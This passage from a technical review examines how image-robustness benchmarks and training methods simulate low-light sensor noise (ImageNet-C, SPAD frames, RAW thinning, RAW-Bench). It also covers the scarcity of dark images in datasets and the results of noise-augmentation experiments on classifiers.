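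The formula also treats stored values as amounts of light, so ImageNet-C has too much noise in bright and middle tones and too little in the shadows, where real low-light photographs look worst. Suppose that a white pixel collects 60 photons. A grey pixel stored at 0.5 would then collect 13, but the benchmark gives it 30. A smaller count varies less in absolute terms, and display encoding hardly changes the size of the variation at this brightness, so the noise in the finished picture would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 0.09 in the benchmark. A dark pixel stored at 0.1 would collect 0.4 photons on average, but the benchmark gives it 6. Its noise should have a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with 0.04 in the benchmark.

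Read noise and dark current are missing too, so a black pixel always stays black. The benchmark's Gaussian noise leaves out shot noise and, like read noise, draws every pixel's error from the same distribution regardless of brightness. At the highest severity its standard deviation is 0.38, equivalent to 1.1 electrons if a white pixel collects three. Clipping then raises the average of a black area from 0 to 0.15. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, but the benchmark never combines it with shot noise in one image, as the Poisson-Gaussian model does.

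A classifier's score on one kind of corruption is the sum of its error rates at the five severity levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The newer ResNet-50 scores 82% on shot noise and 80% on Gaussian noise. It thus makes 18% fewer errors than AlexNet on shot noise, compared with 45% fewer on clean pictures. Because the score combines all five levels, it does not show how quickly accuracy falls as the light dims.

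Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the benchmark for testing and discourage training on its corruptions, because it is supposed to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen. Research on rare corruptions departs from this rule. SharpDRO, for example, uses training sets that include corrupted images (a later section gives the proportions).

### Summing binary frames

A simulated SPAD camera draws detections at random, separately for each frame. Goyal and Gupta simulated such frames from photographs of 200 species of bird and 196 types of car. They set the expected number of detections per frame to one thousandth of the pixel's value on the 0 to 255 scale, plus a rate for false detections. Without false detections, the grey pixel (value 128) has a rate of 0.128 and outputs a 1 in 12% of frames, while a white pixel outputs a 1 in 23%.

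The program draws each frame independently and adds N of them, so each pixel's output is a whole number from 0 to N. For the bird and car pictures, a single frame averages 0.11 photons per pixel and the sum of ten frames averages 1.07. At that rate, 256 frames would average about 27. Changing N can therefore turn one photograph into versions of the same scene at many light levels, which some training methods use.

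Over twelve frames, a white pixel receives about three photons on average, the same as with c = 3 in ImageNet-C. The grey pixel receives 1.54 photons on average, but its expected sum is 1.44 because each frame counts at most one photon. The sum follows a binomial distribution with a variance of 1.27, slightly below its mean. Unlike the ImageNet-C formula, this method leaves the picture dark unless a later step rescales it.

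Goyal and Gupta's simulation assumes that nothing moves between frames and that stored pixel values are proportional to light. They acknowledge that the true relationship is non-linear and say that the model could account for it.

*gQIR* (Garg, Ma and Gupta, 2026), which reconstructs colour pictures from SPAD frames, includes that correction. It simulates its training data by raising each stored value to the power 2.2 before drawing photons. With its settings, the grey pixel has a rate of 0.22 per frame, compared with 0.5 without the correction, and the expected sum over seven frames falls from 2.75 to 1.37. *gQIR* also simulates a colour sensor, in which a filter over each pixel admits only red, green or blue light. The filters usually follow the Bayer pattern, which repeats a square of two green pixels, one red and one blue. *gQIR* chooses one of the pattern's four possible layouts at random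 and keeps only the filter's colour at each pixel.

Goyal and Gupta use the same exposure for every picture, so a photograph of snow yields more photons than one of a black car. Mahalingam, Brown and Ingle (2026), in *Computer Vision with a Superpixelation Camera*, instead adjust the exposure to reach a chosen average. To obtain p photons per pixel from N frames, they multiply the pixel values by

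c = p / (N · I_avg)

where I_avg is the picture's mean value. This makes the average rate p/N in each frame. The formula relies on the approximation 1 − e^(−r) ≈ r, which holds only when the rate r is small. Take a uniformly grey picture and a target of 1 ppp. With ten frames the average sum is 0.95, about 5% too low, but with two frames it is 0.79. Matching the averages makes it easier to compare pictures at one light level, though it also removes the differences in brightness between scenes that a camera with a fixed exposure would record.

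### A more complete sensor model

Gnanasambandam and Chan add the electronics. Their model of a quanta image sensor (QIS) begins with a colour picture x and computes

output = ADC(Poisson(α · CFA(x)) + read noise)

CFA is the colour filter array, which keeps one colour at each pixel. The multiplier α sets the light level, from 0.25 to 4 photons per pixel in the experiments. The analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) converts the result to a whole number from 0 to 31. The simulation also makes some pixels permanently more sensitive than others and adds dark current before the Poisson draw.

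The result resembles RAW data, with one number per pixel instead of three. A standard classifier expects full colour, so Gnanasambandam and Chan put two small trainable layers in front of it to fill in the missing colours. They used pictures of ten animal classes from ImageNet and ten breeds from a collection of dog photographs.

Raising the standard deviation of the read noise from 0.25 electrons to 2 turns the simulated QIS into a conventional sensor. If the converter rounds to the nearest whole number, read noise of 0.25 leaves the electron count unchanged about 95% of the time. With read noise of 2, clipping at zero raises the average reading to 0.8 for an unlit pixel and to about 1.5 for a pixel with a mean of one electron, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Real cameras avoid most of this loss by adding a black level, which the formula lacks. The simulation may therefore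 exaggerate the advantage of the QIS over a conventional sensor.

The formula also does not reverse the display encoding. When the input is a finished photograph, α sets the average number of photons correctly, but the formula distributes them wrongly between light and dark areas. The remedy is to estimate what the sensor recorded before the camera processed the picture.

### Working back to RAW values

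A camera's processor turns a RAW image into a finished picture in several steps. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) lists demosaicking (filling in the two missing colours at each pixel), white balance, noise reduction, tone mapping and conversion to a standard colour space. *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising* (Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to run an approximation of this process backwards, which researchers call unprocessing.

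The program reverses the last step first. It undoes the tone curve and the display encoding, which lowers the grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.22. It then converts the colours back to the sensor's and undoes the white balance. If the camera had doubled its red values to make white objects look white, for example, the pixel's red value would fall to 0.11. Finally, it discards two of the three colour values at each pixel. The program can then add shot noise and read noise to values that are nearly proportional to light.

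Some classifiers work on the resulting RAW image directly. For the others, the program has to convert the noisy values back into a normal picture, which changes the noise. Demosaicking spreads an error at one pixel to its neighbours, and white balance amplifies the errors in some colours more than in others. A finished low-light photograph therefore tends to have coloured blotches, which the ImageNet-C formula cannot produce because it draws each value independently.

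*Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) describes an object detector for dark images trained on VOC and COCO, two standard datasets of ordinary photographs. According to the description of its code on Ecosyste.ms, the steps are unprocessing, degradation and then camera processing. *Learning to Jointly Deblur, Demosaick and Denoise Raw Images* (2021) uses the pipeline of Brooks and colleagues to generate unlimited blurry, noisy RAW images, on the grounds that RAW or linear values are better for modelling noise.

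Unprocessing lets researchers use large labelled collections for RAW-based training. PASCAL RAW, a collection of real RAW photographs, contains only 4,259 images. Pais and colleagues report that the best object detector in the paper introducing AODRaw, a newer RAW collection, was trained first on ImageNet pictures converted to RAW and then on real RAW images.

Unprocessing usually has to rely on typical camera settings because the original ones are unknown. It also cannot restore information that the camera discarded. A white wall and a bright lamp may both have the maximum stored value, although the lamp gave off hundreds of times more light. A real photograph taken at one hundredth of the exposure would still show a bright lamp, but the simulated one shows the lamp as dim as the wall.

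### Thinning a real RAW image

A well-lit RAW image has no camera processing to undo. Subtracting the black level from each pixel value and dividing by the gain gives an estimate of the number of electrons at that pixel. To simulate fewer photons arriving, a program can then keep each electron with probability p and delete the rest, which statisticians call thinning.

Thinning works because a randomly thinned Poisson count is still Poisson. Let K, the original count, have mean λ, and let J be the number of electrons that remain. Given K = k, J follows a binomial distribution. The overall probability of j remaining electrons is therefore

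P(J = j) = Σ_{k≥j} [e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!] · [k! / (j!(k−j)!)] · pʲ (1−p)^(k−j)

The two factors k! cancel. Writing m for the number of deleted electrons, k − j, gives

P(J = j) = e^(−λ) (pλ)ʲ / j! · Σ_{m≥0} [(1−p)λ]ᵐ / m!

The sum over m is the series for e^((1−p)λ), so

P(J = j) = e^(−pλ) (pλ)ʲ / j!

The resulting count has a Poisson distribution with mean pλ, exactly as it would if the pixel had received a fraction p of the light. The simulation requires only the count the camera recorded, not λ.

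Multiplying the counts by p gives an image with too little noise. Suppose a white pixel in the RAW image collects 10,000 electrons and p is 0.0003, which reduces the white pixel to three electrons. The grey pixel has 22% of the light, or about 2,180 electrons, and an SNR of 47. Multiplying by p changes its mean to 0.65 but leaves the SNR at 47. Thinning gives the same mean but lowers the SNR to 0.81, as real dim light would.

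Another shortcut multiplies the recorded count by p and draws a new Poisson number with that mean. This counts some of the noise twice, because the recorded count already varies from one exposure to the next. The variance becomes pλ(1 + p) instead of pλ. The excess is negligible at p = 0.0003 but reaches 50% at p = 0.5.

The table compares three methods for the grey pixel when a white pixel has an expected count of about three. It leaves out dark current, read noise and white balance.

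| Method | Share of white's light | Expected count | Chance of zero | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, c = 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 22% | finished picture at nearly normal brightness |
| Twelve binary frames, no correction for encoding | 50% | 1.5 | 22% | whole number from 0 to 12 |
| Thinned RAW image | 22% | 0.65 | 52% | RAW value near the black level |

The first two methods agree because both treat the stored value as light. Thinning leaves the same pixel empty more than half the time.

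Thinning a real image reduces the original read noise along with the signal, so the program has to add new read noise. It also reduces black-level errors and stripes across rows, which stay at full strength in a real dark photograph, and dark current, which would stay the same in a real camera for the same exposure time. Pixels that reached their maximum in the original become too dark, as they do after unprocessing.

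Pais and colleagues tested the AODRaw detector, which was trained on real RAW photographs, on reduced-light RAW images. They selected 500 brightly lit people and produced images of them at a range of light levels, both with the camera's gain unchanged and with it raised to compensate for the missing light. They measured mean average precision, which scores how accurately a detector finds and outlines objects from 0 to 1. The detector scored 0.30 at the highest light level. At an average of 11 electrons per pixel within a person's outline, it scored 0.06 with the gain unchanged and 0.24 with the gain raised. At three electrons, the scores were 0.00 and 0.20.

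Raising the gain prevented most of the loss at 11 electrons without adding photons, so most of that loss came from unfamiliar, very low pixel values. Benchmarks that keep their images bright, such as ImageNet-C, miss this kind of failure. A later section covers how closely these simulated images match real dark ones.

### RAW-Bench

Pais and colleagues cite earlier work by Cui and Harada for their method of reducing the light. The version that Cui and colleagues published in 2025 multiplies a RAW value x by a light factor l and adds Gaussian noise, rather than deleting individual electrons. The noise has a variance of δᵣ² + δₛ·l·x, where the first term represents read noise and the second shot noise. As printed, the formula adds the reduced signal l·x twice, once directly and once as the mean of the noise. This would make the picture twice as bright as intended, so the noise presumably has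 a mean of zero.

Cui and colleagues use this formula in RAW-Bench, a benchmark that applies 17 kinds of corruption to RAW images. These include low light, overexposure, lens flare, weather, blur and a change of camera. A separate "sensor noise" corruption adds shot noise, read noise and the rounding error of a 12-bit converter without changing the brightness. RAW-Bench excludes errors that arise in later processing, such as a wrong white balance.

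The low-light factor l varies randomly between 0.05 and 0.4, which is moderate compared with the other simulations. If the grey pixel starts with 2,180 electrons, it has 109 at the darkest setting, with an SNR of about 10. The method keeps the original image's noise, scaled by l, and adds the full shot noise expected at the lower light level. So, as with the second shortcut above, the shot-noise variance is too high by a factor of 1 + l, or 5% in the darkest images and 40% in the brightest.

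RAW-Bench tests object detection and segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel), but not whole-image classification. The detection part uses PASCAL RAW, and the segmentation part uses 1,153 photographs from an iPhone XS Max. The table gives results for networks that take RAW images as input. One set was trained only on normal images, and the other on images with the same corruption as the test. Detection scores are mean average precision, and segmentation scores measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Both are percentages.

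| Test images | Detection, normal training | Detection, matched training | Segmentation, normal training | Segmentation, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7 | – | 57.6 | – |
| Low light | 74.9 | 80.3 | 29.7 | 51.3 |
| Sensor noise | 82.9 | 86.2 | 32.4 | 50.5 |
| Low light and flare | 17.5 | 64.3 | 6.1 | 47.1 |

In low light, matched training recovered about 40% of the lost detection score and nearly 80% of the lost segmentation score. Shot noise cannot explain the part that training recovered, since both sets of networks were tested on images with the same amount of it. Dim scenes also often contain bright lamps, and flare from their reflections inside the lens lowered the normally trained networks' scores far more than low light alone did.

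## Why dark, noisy images are rare in training sets, and what their rarity does

Cameras, photographers and dataset builders all reduce the number of noisy low-light pictures in training sets. In a dim scene, a camera keeps its shutter open longer to collect more photons, and its software smooths away part of the remaining noise. A long exposure works only if the camera and the scene stay still. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) calculates that in a bright office (500 lux), more than half of the frames from a head-worn camera would be blurred or have a signal-to-noise ratio below 10. In a typical family room (50 lux), noise or blur would severely degrade almost all of them.

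Most labelled collections consist of pictures that people chose to put online. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) point out in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* that the uploaders have already judged these pictures good enough to share. The builders of popular datasets then typically discard any that still look too poor. Keeping them costs money, as Chiu and colleagues found when they paid workers to caption 39,181 photographs that blind people had taken with the phone app VizWiz. About $3,829 and 379 hours of work went on pictures with unrecognisable content.

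The VizWiz photographs bypassed the first filter because the photographers could not check them. Workers labelled 5.6% of them as too dark, and just over 40% of those were unrecognisable, compared with 14.8% of all the photographs. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) reports poor lighting in 64% of 316 diary entries by blind and low-vision users, but this includes shadows and backlighting as well as darkness. Researchers often treat low-quality photographs like these as edge cases or exclude them from analysis, according to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025).

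### Measured shares

Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, estimated how many low-light pictures three standard datasets contain.

| Dataset | Low-light images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 353 | 1.34% |
| COCO | 565 | 0.23% |
| ImageNet | 450 | 0.03% |

The 2012 training set of ImageNet has 255 such pictures for 1,000 categories, or about one for every four categories.

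A looser definition of darkness gives a higher share. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of the same category. The annotators marked 515 of them (1.0%) as darker, along with 99 of 12,000 training images (0.8%). Loh and Chan found only 38 low-light pictures in the same 2012 validation set. An image can be darker than is typical for its category without showing a dark scene, and this milder darkness seems to cause classifiers little trouble. Most of the 209 classifiers that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared did relatively well on images that differed from the typical ones mainly in being darker, though there were only 123 such images.

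Both counts measure darkness rather than noise. A night photograph taken on a tripod can be nearly free of noise, and nobody knows how many photons reached the sensor for most pictures on the web. Gnanasambandam and Chan note that images at 1 photon per pixel are much noisier than the "heavy noise" images in earlier work on low-light classification. Images that noisy probably make up well under 0.03% of ImageNet.

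### Mixing bright and dark images

To make up for the shortage, Loh and Chan assembled the Exclusively Dark (ExDark) dataset, with 7,363 low-light pictures in 12 categories such as bicycle, bottle and cat. They found most of the pictures by searching websites for words like "nighttime", and took others from films, existing datasets and their own cameras. Dedicated low-light collections are still small. *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) lists ExDark alongside NightCity, which has 4,297 outdoor images.

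Loh and Chan used ExDark to measure how the mix of bright and dark training images affects accuracy. They took a ResNet-50 network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 3,000 images, 250 per category. The bright images came from COCO and the dark ones from ExDark. Loh and Chan varied the ratio of bright to dark images but kept the total fixed.

| Bright : dark | Accuracy on bright test images | Accuracy on dark test images |
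|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 62.8% | 43.2% |
| 9 : 1 | 63.3% | 48.9% |
| 8 : 2 | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| 5 : 5 | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| 1 : 9 | 55.4% | 62.3% |
| 0 : 10 | 46.3% | 62.6% |

The first few dark pictures helped most. Replacing a tenth of the bright pictures with dark ones, about 25 per category, raised accuracy on dark images by 5.7 percentage points without lowering accuracy on bright ones. Replacing the last tenth added only 0.3 points on dark images and lowered accuracy on bright ones by 9 points. Extra bright pictures also helped, but less efficiently. Training on every relevant COCO picture instead of the 3,000 raised accuracy on dark images from 43.2% to 50.8%, still below the 52.8% from the small set with one-fifth dark pictures.

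Loh and Chan conclude that bright and dark images need separate models, partly because the network trained on an even mix did no better on either kind than a network trained on that kind alone. But the mixed network was trained on only half as many images of each kind. When they doubled its training set to 3,000 bright and 3,000 dark images, it reached 63.3% on bright images and 63.7% on dark ones, slightly better than both specialised networks. This suggests that the main problem was a shortage of examples, not a conflict between the two kinds.

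Part of the effect may come from how the pictures show objects rather than from light. COCO pictures often contain small or partly hidden objects, whereas ExDark pictures mostly show whole objects, so a network trained on ExDark also learns that collection's style. Darkness could have destroyed information even if accuracy on the two test sets is similar, because the ExDark pictures might have been easier to classify in good light.

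### The Poisson severity model

Huang and colleagues study scarcity with artificial training sets, in which they control how many images have each level of corruption. They give each image a severity s, from 0 (clean) to 5 (worst), with probability

P(s) = e^(−1) / s!

This is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (Holland and Hamada, 2024), which repeats the experiments, caps the severity at 5 by defining it as min(S, 5), where S is the Poisson number. The table gives the expected numbers for 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

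| Severity | Share | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 18,394 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 18,394 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 9,197 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 3,066 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 766 |
| 5 | 0.37% | 183 |

The real groups are smaller, because the program sets aside about a fifth of the images for validation. That leaves about 146 images at severity 5, or 15 for each CIFAR-10 category. CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size, has 100 categories, so each gets 1.5 images on average and about 23 get none.

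Let p_s be the share of images at severity s and L_s their average loss. The overall loss and its gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss, are

L = Σ p_s L_s and ∇L = Σ p_s ∇L_s

Suppose the loss is 2.3 at severity 5 and 0.1 at every other level. The overall loss is then 0.108, of which severity 5 images contribute 0.008. Their average gradient would have to be 100 times larger than that of the clean images to have the same effect on the weights. Training uses batches of 100 images, and 69% of batches contain no image at severity 5.

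Scarcity delays learning from the worst images but need not prevent it, because this imbalance shrinks as training proceeds. With cross-entropy, an image's pull on the score of its correct category is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability that the network gives that category. At the start, q is about 0.1 for every CIFAR-10 image, so the worst group accounts for 0.37% of the total pull. If q later reaches 0.999 for all the other images but stays at 0.1 for the worst group, the 183 images in that group have a total pull of 165, compared with 50 for the other 49,817.

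Holland and Hamada point out that the large network in Huang and colleagues' experiments can learn to classify every training image correctly, however corrupted. The lasting problem for such a network is generalising from 15 examples per category. In a small network that cannot fit every training image, the low weight of the most corrupted images remains a problem throughout training.

Average accuracy hides errors on the rare group just as average loss does. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 92.5% accuracy on clean test images and 78.8% on images with shot noise at severity 5. Average accuracy weighted by the Poisson shares is 90.9%, and it would drop by only 0.3 points if accuracy at severity 5 fell to zero. Balanced accuracy, which weights the six levels equally, is 87.3% and would drop by 13 points.

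### Too few examples or too little information

The lower accuracy at severity 5 has two possible causes. The network saw few such images, and each contains less information about its category. More examples would help only with the first. Huang and colleagues used the same severity shares for several types of corruption, so comparing those types gives a partial check on the two causes. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training on ImageNet-30, a selection of 30 ImageNet categories.

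| Corruption | Clean | Severity 5 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 86.8% | 78.2% | 8.6 |
| Snow | 86.7% | 75.6% | 11.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.5% | 65.3% | 22.2 |
| Shot noise | 86.9% | 64.6% | 22.3 |

Images at severity 5 were equally rare in all four cases, so rarity alone cannot explain why noise reduced accuracy more than twice as much as JPEG compression did. The noise may have destroyed more information, or it may be harder to learn from a few examples.

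Varying the number of examples can separate these explanations. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, developed this approach for predictions that are less accurate for some groups of people than for others. They model a group's error as

error(n) = α·n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples from that group. The first term shrinks as n grows. The floor δ combines the error that no classifier could avoid with any error caused by an unsuitable model. If the curve for dark images is still falling steeply, collecting more of them will help. If it has flattened, a better sensor or a different network is needed.

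The error floor is hard to estimate from small datasets. Loh and Chan's dark-only networks had an error of 44.5% with 1,500 training pictures and 37.4% with 3,000. A curve with no floor and a curve with a floor of 30% both fit these two points. For 6,000 pictures, the first predicts an error of 31.5% and the second 33.8%, a difference that variation between training runs could easily hide. The drop in error from 1,500 to 3,000 pictures does show that scarcity still mattered at 1,500.

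A cleaner experiment would use the same scenes at every light level. *3L-D* (2026) provides suitable images, though they would need category labels. It photographs each scene once in normal light and at five night-time levels, the brightest of which corresponds to a full moon in a clear sky. Researchers could train one network on the bright versions and another on the same number of dark versions, then test each at its own light level. Any difference in accuracy would come from the light. They could then measure the effect of scarcity by removing most of the dark training images and seeing how much further accuracy falls. Repeating the comparison with more scenes would show whether the gap between the two networks shrinks with more data or persists, as it should if the dark images lack information.

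The VizWiz photographs give a rough idea of how often dark images lack the information needed to recognise their content. People could recognise the content of nearly 60% of the pictures labelled too dark, so a classifier's errors on those are probably avoidable. The rest may lack the necessary information, although blur or poor framing could be why people failed to recognise some of them.

### Does real corruption follow the model?

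Huang and colleagues derive the Poisson distribution by assuming that imaginary "noise photons" arrive independently. These photons have the opposite effect to real ones, since a count of zero produces a perfect image in the severity model but a black image in a camera.

From severity 1 to severity 5, the variance of the shot noise before clipping grows 20-fold in ImageNet-C and 10-fold in CIFAR-10-C. If the severity level were a count of equal, independent disturbances, the variance would grow only 5-fold, because the variances of independent errors add.

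The physical argument gives even less support for applying the same frequencies to JPEG compression and snow. Huang and colleagues mention changes of platform, redistribution and transmission as possible sources of noise photons. This makes some sense for JPEG compression, since a picture may lose quality each time someone saves it again, but the amount of snow in a photograph depends on the weather. The argument also doesn't explain why both should have a mean of exactly 1.

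Data on real photographs support the idea that more severe defects are less common, but not that their severity follows a Poisson distribution in particular. In *Learning to Detect Multiple Photographic Defects*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2016) collected ratings of bad exposure, noise and other defects for 12,853 randomly chosen photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Most had no exposure problem or a mild one, with a long tail of worse cases, and the noise ratings were distributed similarly. Many distributions have this shape, and Yu and colleagues do not report fitting a Poisson distribution.

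*Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) scores each VizWiz photograph from 0 to 5, the number of workers out of five who found its quality too poor for a caption. The average score is 0.63, and the last column shows a Poisson distribution with that mean.

| Level | Severity model (mean 1) | Workers rejecting the photograph | Poisson (mean 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 68.5% | 53.4% |
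| 1 | 36.8% | 16.7% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 (model: 5 or more) | 0.37% | 2.2% | 0.05% |

Neither Poisson distribution fits. The real photographs include more flawless pictures and many more at the worst level, about 40 times as many as under the Poisson distribution with the same mean. The comparison is rough because the votes cover every kind of flaw and measure agreement between people rather than noise strength. Pictures taken by blind photographers are also not typical of those on the web.

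Other benchmarks make different assumptions. *RobustCLEVR* (2023) draws corruption strengths either from a uniform distribution, which makes severe cases as common as mild ones, or mostly from a half-normal distribution (the right half of a bell curve).

The size of the worst group, severity 5, depends heavily on the assumed mean. Out of 50,000 images, that group has about 9 if the mean is 0.5, 183 if it is 1, and about 2,630 if it is 2. A training method that works well with 183 severe examples might have too little to learn from if there are only 9, and might do little better than ordinary training if there are 2,630.

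## Adding noise to the training images

If a program can turn clean photographs into realistic noisy ones, severe examples no longer have to be scarce. The simplest way to use it is noise augmentation. Each time a photograph comes up in training, the program draws a noise level, makes a noisy copy and gives the network that copy with the original label, since a noisy picture of a dog still shows a dog. The loss and weight updates are computed as in ordinary training. The program draws new random numbers each time, so the network cannot succeed by memorising a particular pattern of noise.

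The program can draw each severity from 0 to 5 with equal probability, however rare severe noise is in the original collection. With 50,000 photographs, about 8,300 would have severity 5 in each pass through the data, compared with 183 under the Poisson severity model. A different set of photographs would have severity 5 each time, so over a hundred passes each photograph would appear at that severity about 17 times on average.

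### What the noise does to the weights

The effect of added noise is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results. Let y be the target and let the loss be the squared difference between the sum and y. Now add to each pixel an independent random error δⱼ with mean zero and variance σ². The average loss over all possible errors is

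E[(Σ wⱼ(xⱼ + δⱼ) − y)²] = (Σ wⱼxⱼ − y)² + σ² Σ wⱼ²

The cross terms vanish because the errors are independent and average zero. Training on infinitely many noisy copies is therefore the same as training on the clean images with a penalty on large weights, a method known as ridge regression. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) derives this result and versions for other kinds of noise. The equivalence is exact for linear regression, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes.

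The penalty favours averaging over pixels. If 100 pixels show the same surface and have the same clean value, a weight of 1 on one pixel gives the same clean output as a weight of 0.01 on each, but the penalty is σ² in the first case and 0.01σ² in the second. The model therefore learns to pool neighbouring pixels, which also raises the signal-to-noise ratio.

With shot noise, the variance depends on the signal. In the ImageNet-C formula, a pixel with stored value x has a variance of x/c before clipping, so the penalty becomes

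(1/c) Σ x̄ⱼ wⱼ²

where x̄ⱼ is the average value of pixel j over the training images. At c = 3, the squared weight of a pixel with an average value of 0.8 is multiplied by 0.27, and that of a pixel with an average of 0.1 by only 0.03. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.38 gives both pixels the same factor, 0.14. A linear model trained with this shot noise thus relies more on dark areas. That would suit RAW images with little read noise, but it could backfire on finished photographs, because display encoding amplifies the noise in the shadows and the ImageNet-C formula leaves this out.

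Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared loss. For a linear model with two categories, van der Maaten and colleagues give an approximation that amounts to a penalty of ½·p(1 − p)·V per image, where p is the predicted probability of one category and V is the variance the noise adds to the model's score. The factor in front of V is 0.125 when p is 0.5 and 0.005 when p is 0.99. Noise therefore constrains the weights mainly through images the model is unsure about.

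The correspondence is looser for neural networks. The review *Quantum machine learning* (2017) cites a 1995 proof that training a network with squared loss on noisy inputs approximates training it on clean inputs with a related penalty. The approximation is meant for weak noise, so it is only a rough guide to the experiments below that use a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From one kind of noise to another

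A camera's noise rarely matches the simulated noise exactly, so it matters whether training on one kind helps with another. Early results were discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 everyday categories. They trained one network on images with uniform noise, which adds a random number between −w and w to each pixel, and another on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They chose the training noise level at random, with equal probability, from the eight levels used in testing.

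Each network outperformed human observers on the distortion it had trained on, where human data existed (there were none for salt-and-pepper noise). On the other kind of noise, however, both networks' accuracy was close to chance (6.25%). Training on more types of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on every distortion in the experiment except one of the two noise types. Their accuracy on the omitted type was 11 to 14%, whereas a network trained on it exceeded 70%.

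Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) came to a much more favourable conclusion in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify clean ImageNet images and continued training it with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. One version always used a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. Another drew σ uniformly from the five levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which range from 0.08 to 0.38.

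The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severity levels. Impulse noise is a broader name for salt-and-pepper-type noise. The last column gives the average over the 12 non-noise corruptions, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 27% | 24% | 42.3% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 41% | 38% | 50.4% |
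| Speckle noise | – | 58% | 49% | about 45% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 59% | 57% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, five levels | 76.1% | 65% | 64% | 45.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 66% | 64% | 47.7% |

Training with Gaussian noise at five levels raised accuracy on shot noise from 27% to 65%, which closes more than three quarters of the gap to clean images. This is partly because the two kinds of noise are similar in this benchmark. Both change each value independently, and at a grey pixel their standard deviations are similar at every severity. The gain on impulse noise is more surprising given the results of Geirhos and colleagues. Training with σ = 0.5 also raised accuracy on corruptions that damage fine detail, from 45% to 55% on pixelated images and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. Accuracy fell slightly on fog and did not change on low contrast.

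Rusak and colleagues conclude that one well-chosen σ is enough, and that drawing from several is worse for corruptions other than noise. On shot noise, however, their five levels did better than the single σ, by 65% to 59%. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) recommends random strengths, arguing that a network memorises a fixed strength and then generalises poorly to other noise. The comparison in the table can't confirm this explanation, because the five levels were also weaker than 0.5 and matched the Gaussian noise in the test.

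For the last row, the classifier trains on noise from a second network, which learns to produce the most damaging noise. The errors can follow any distribution, provided that they are independent from pixel to pixel and have a fixed overall size, about the same as for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The classifier trains on samples of earlier noise as well as the current noise, so that it stays robust to the earlier kinds. For shot noise, this procedure gained only one point over training with Gaussian noise at five levels.

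### Why the two studies disagree

Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the far stronger noise that Geirhos and colleagues used. The settings support this. Geirhos and colleagues first reduced picture contrast to 30%, so pixel values fell between 0.35 and 0.65. Uniform noise with w = 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.52 before clipping. Relative to the reduced contrast, that is equivalent to 1.7 in a picture at full contrast, more than three times the 0.5 that Rusak and colleagues found best. Three of the eight noise levels exceed 0.5 after this adjustment for contrast.

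The low contrast may also have allowed a shortcut. No pixel in the original picture could be fully black or white, so a network could learn to ignore all black or white pixels as salt-and-pepper noise. This rule does not help against moderate uniform noise, which changes every pixel a little. Geirhos and colleagues did not test for such a shortcut, but it would explain how a network could handle salt-and-pepper noise well and fail on uniform noise.

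The networks also had different starting points. Rusak and colleagues began with a trained network and kept half of each batch clean so the network could retain features that already worked. Training from scratch with Gaussian noise gave them worse results. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed.

Later work suggests that transfer depends on how similar the training alterations are to the test corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) measured this similarity as distance in a space of image features, and networks tended to do better when the distance was smaller. Several augmentation methods did much worse on corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-C itself. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) instead adds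 noise inside the network, shaped by the network's responses to one type of corruption. The benefit transferred to a limited degree among corruptions that add noise or change brightness, and it transferred best between Gaussian and impulse noise.

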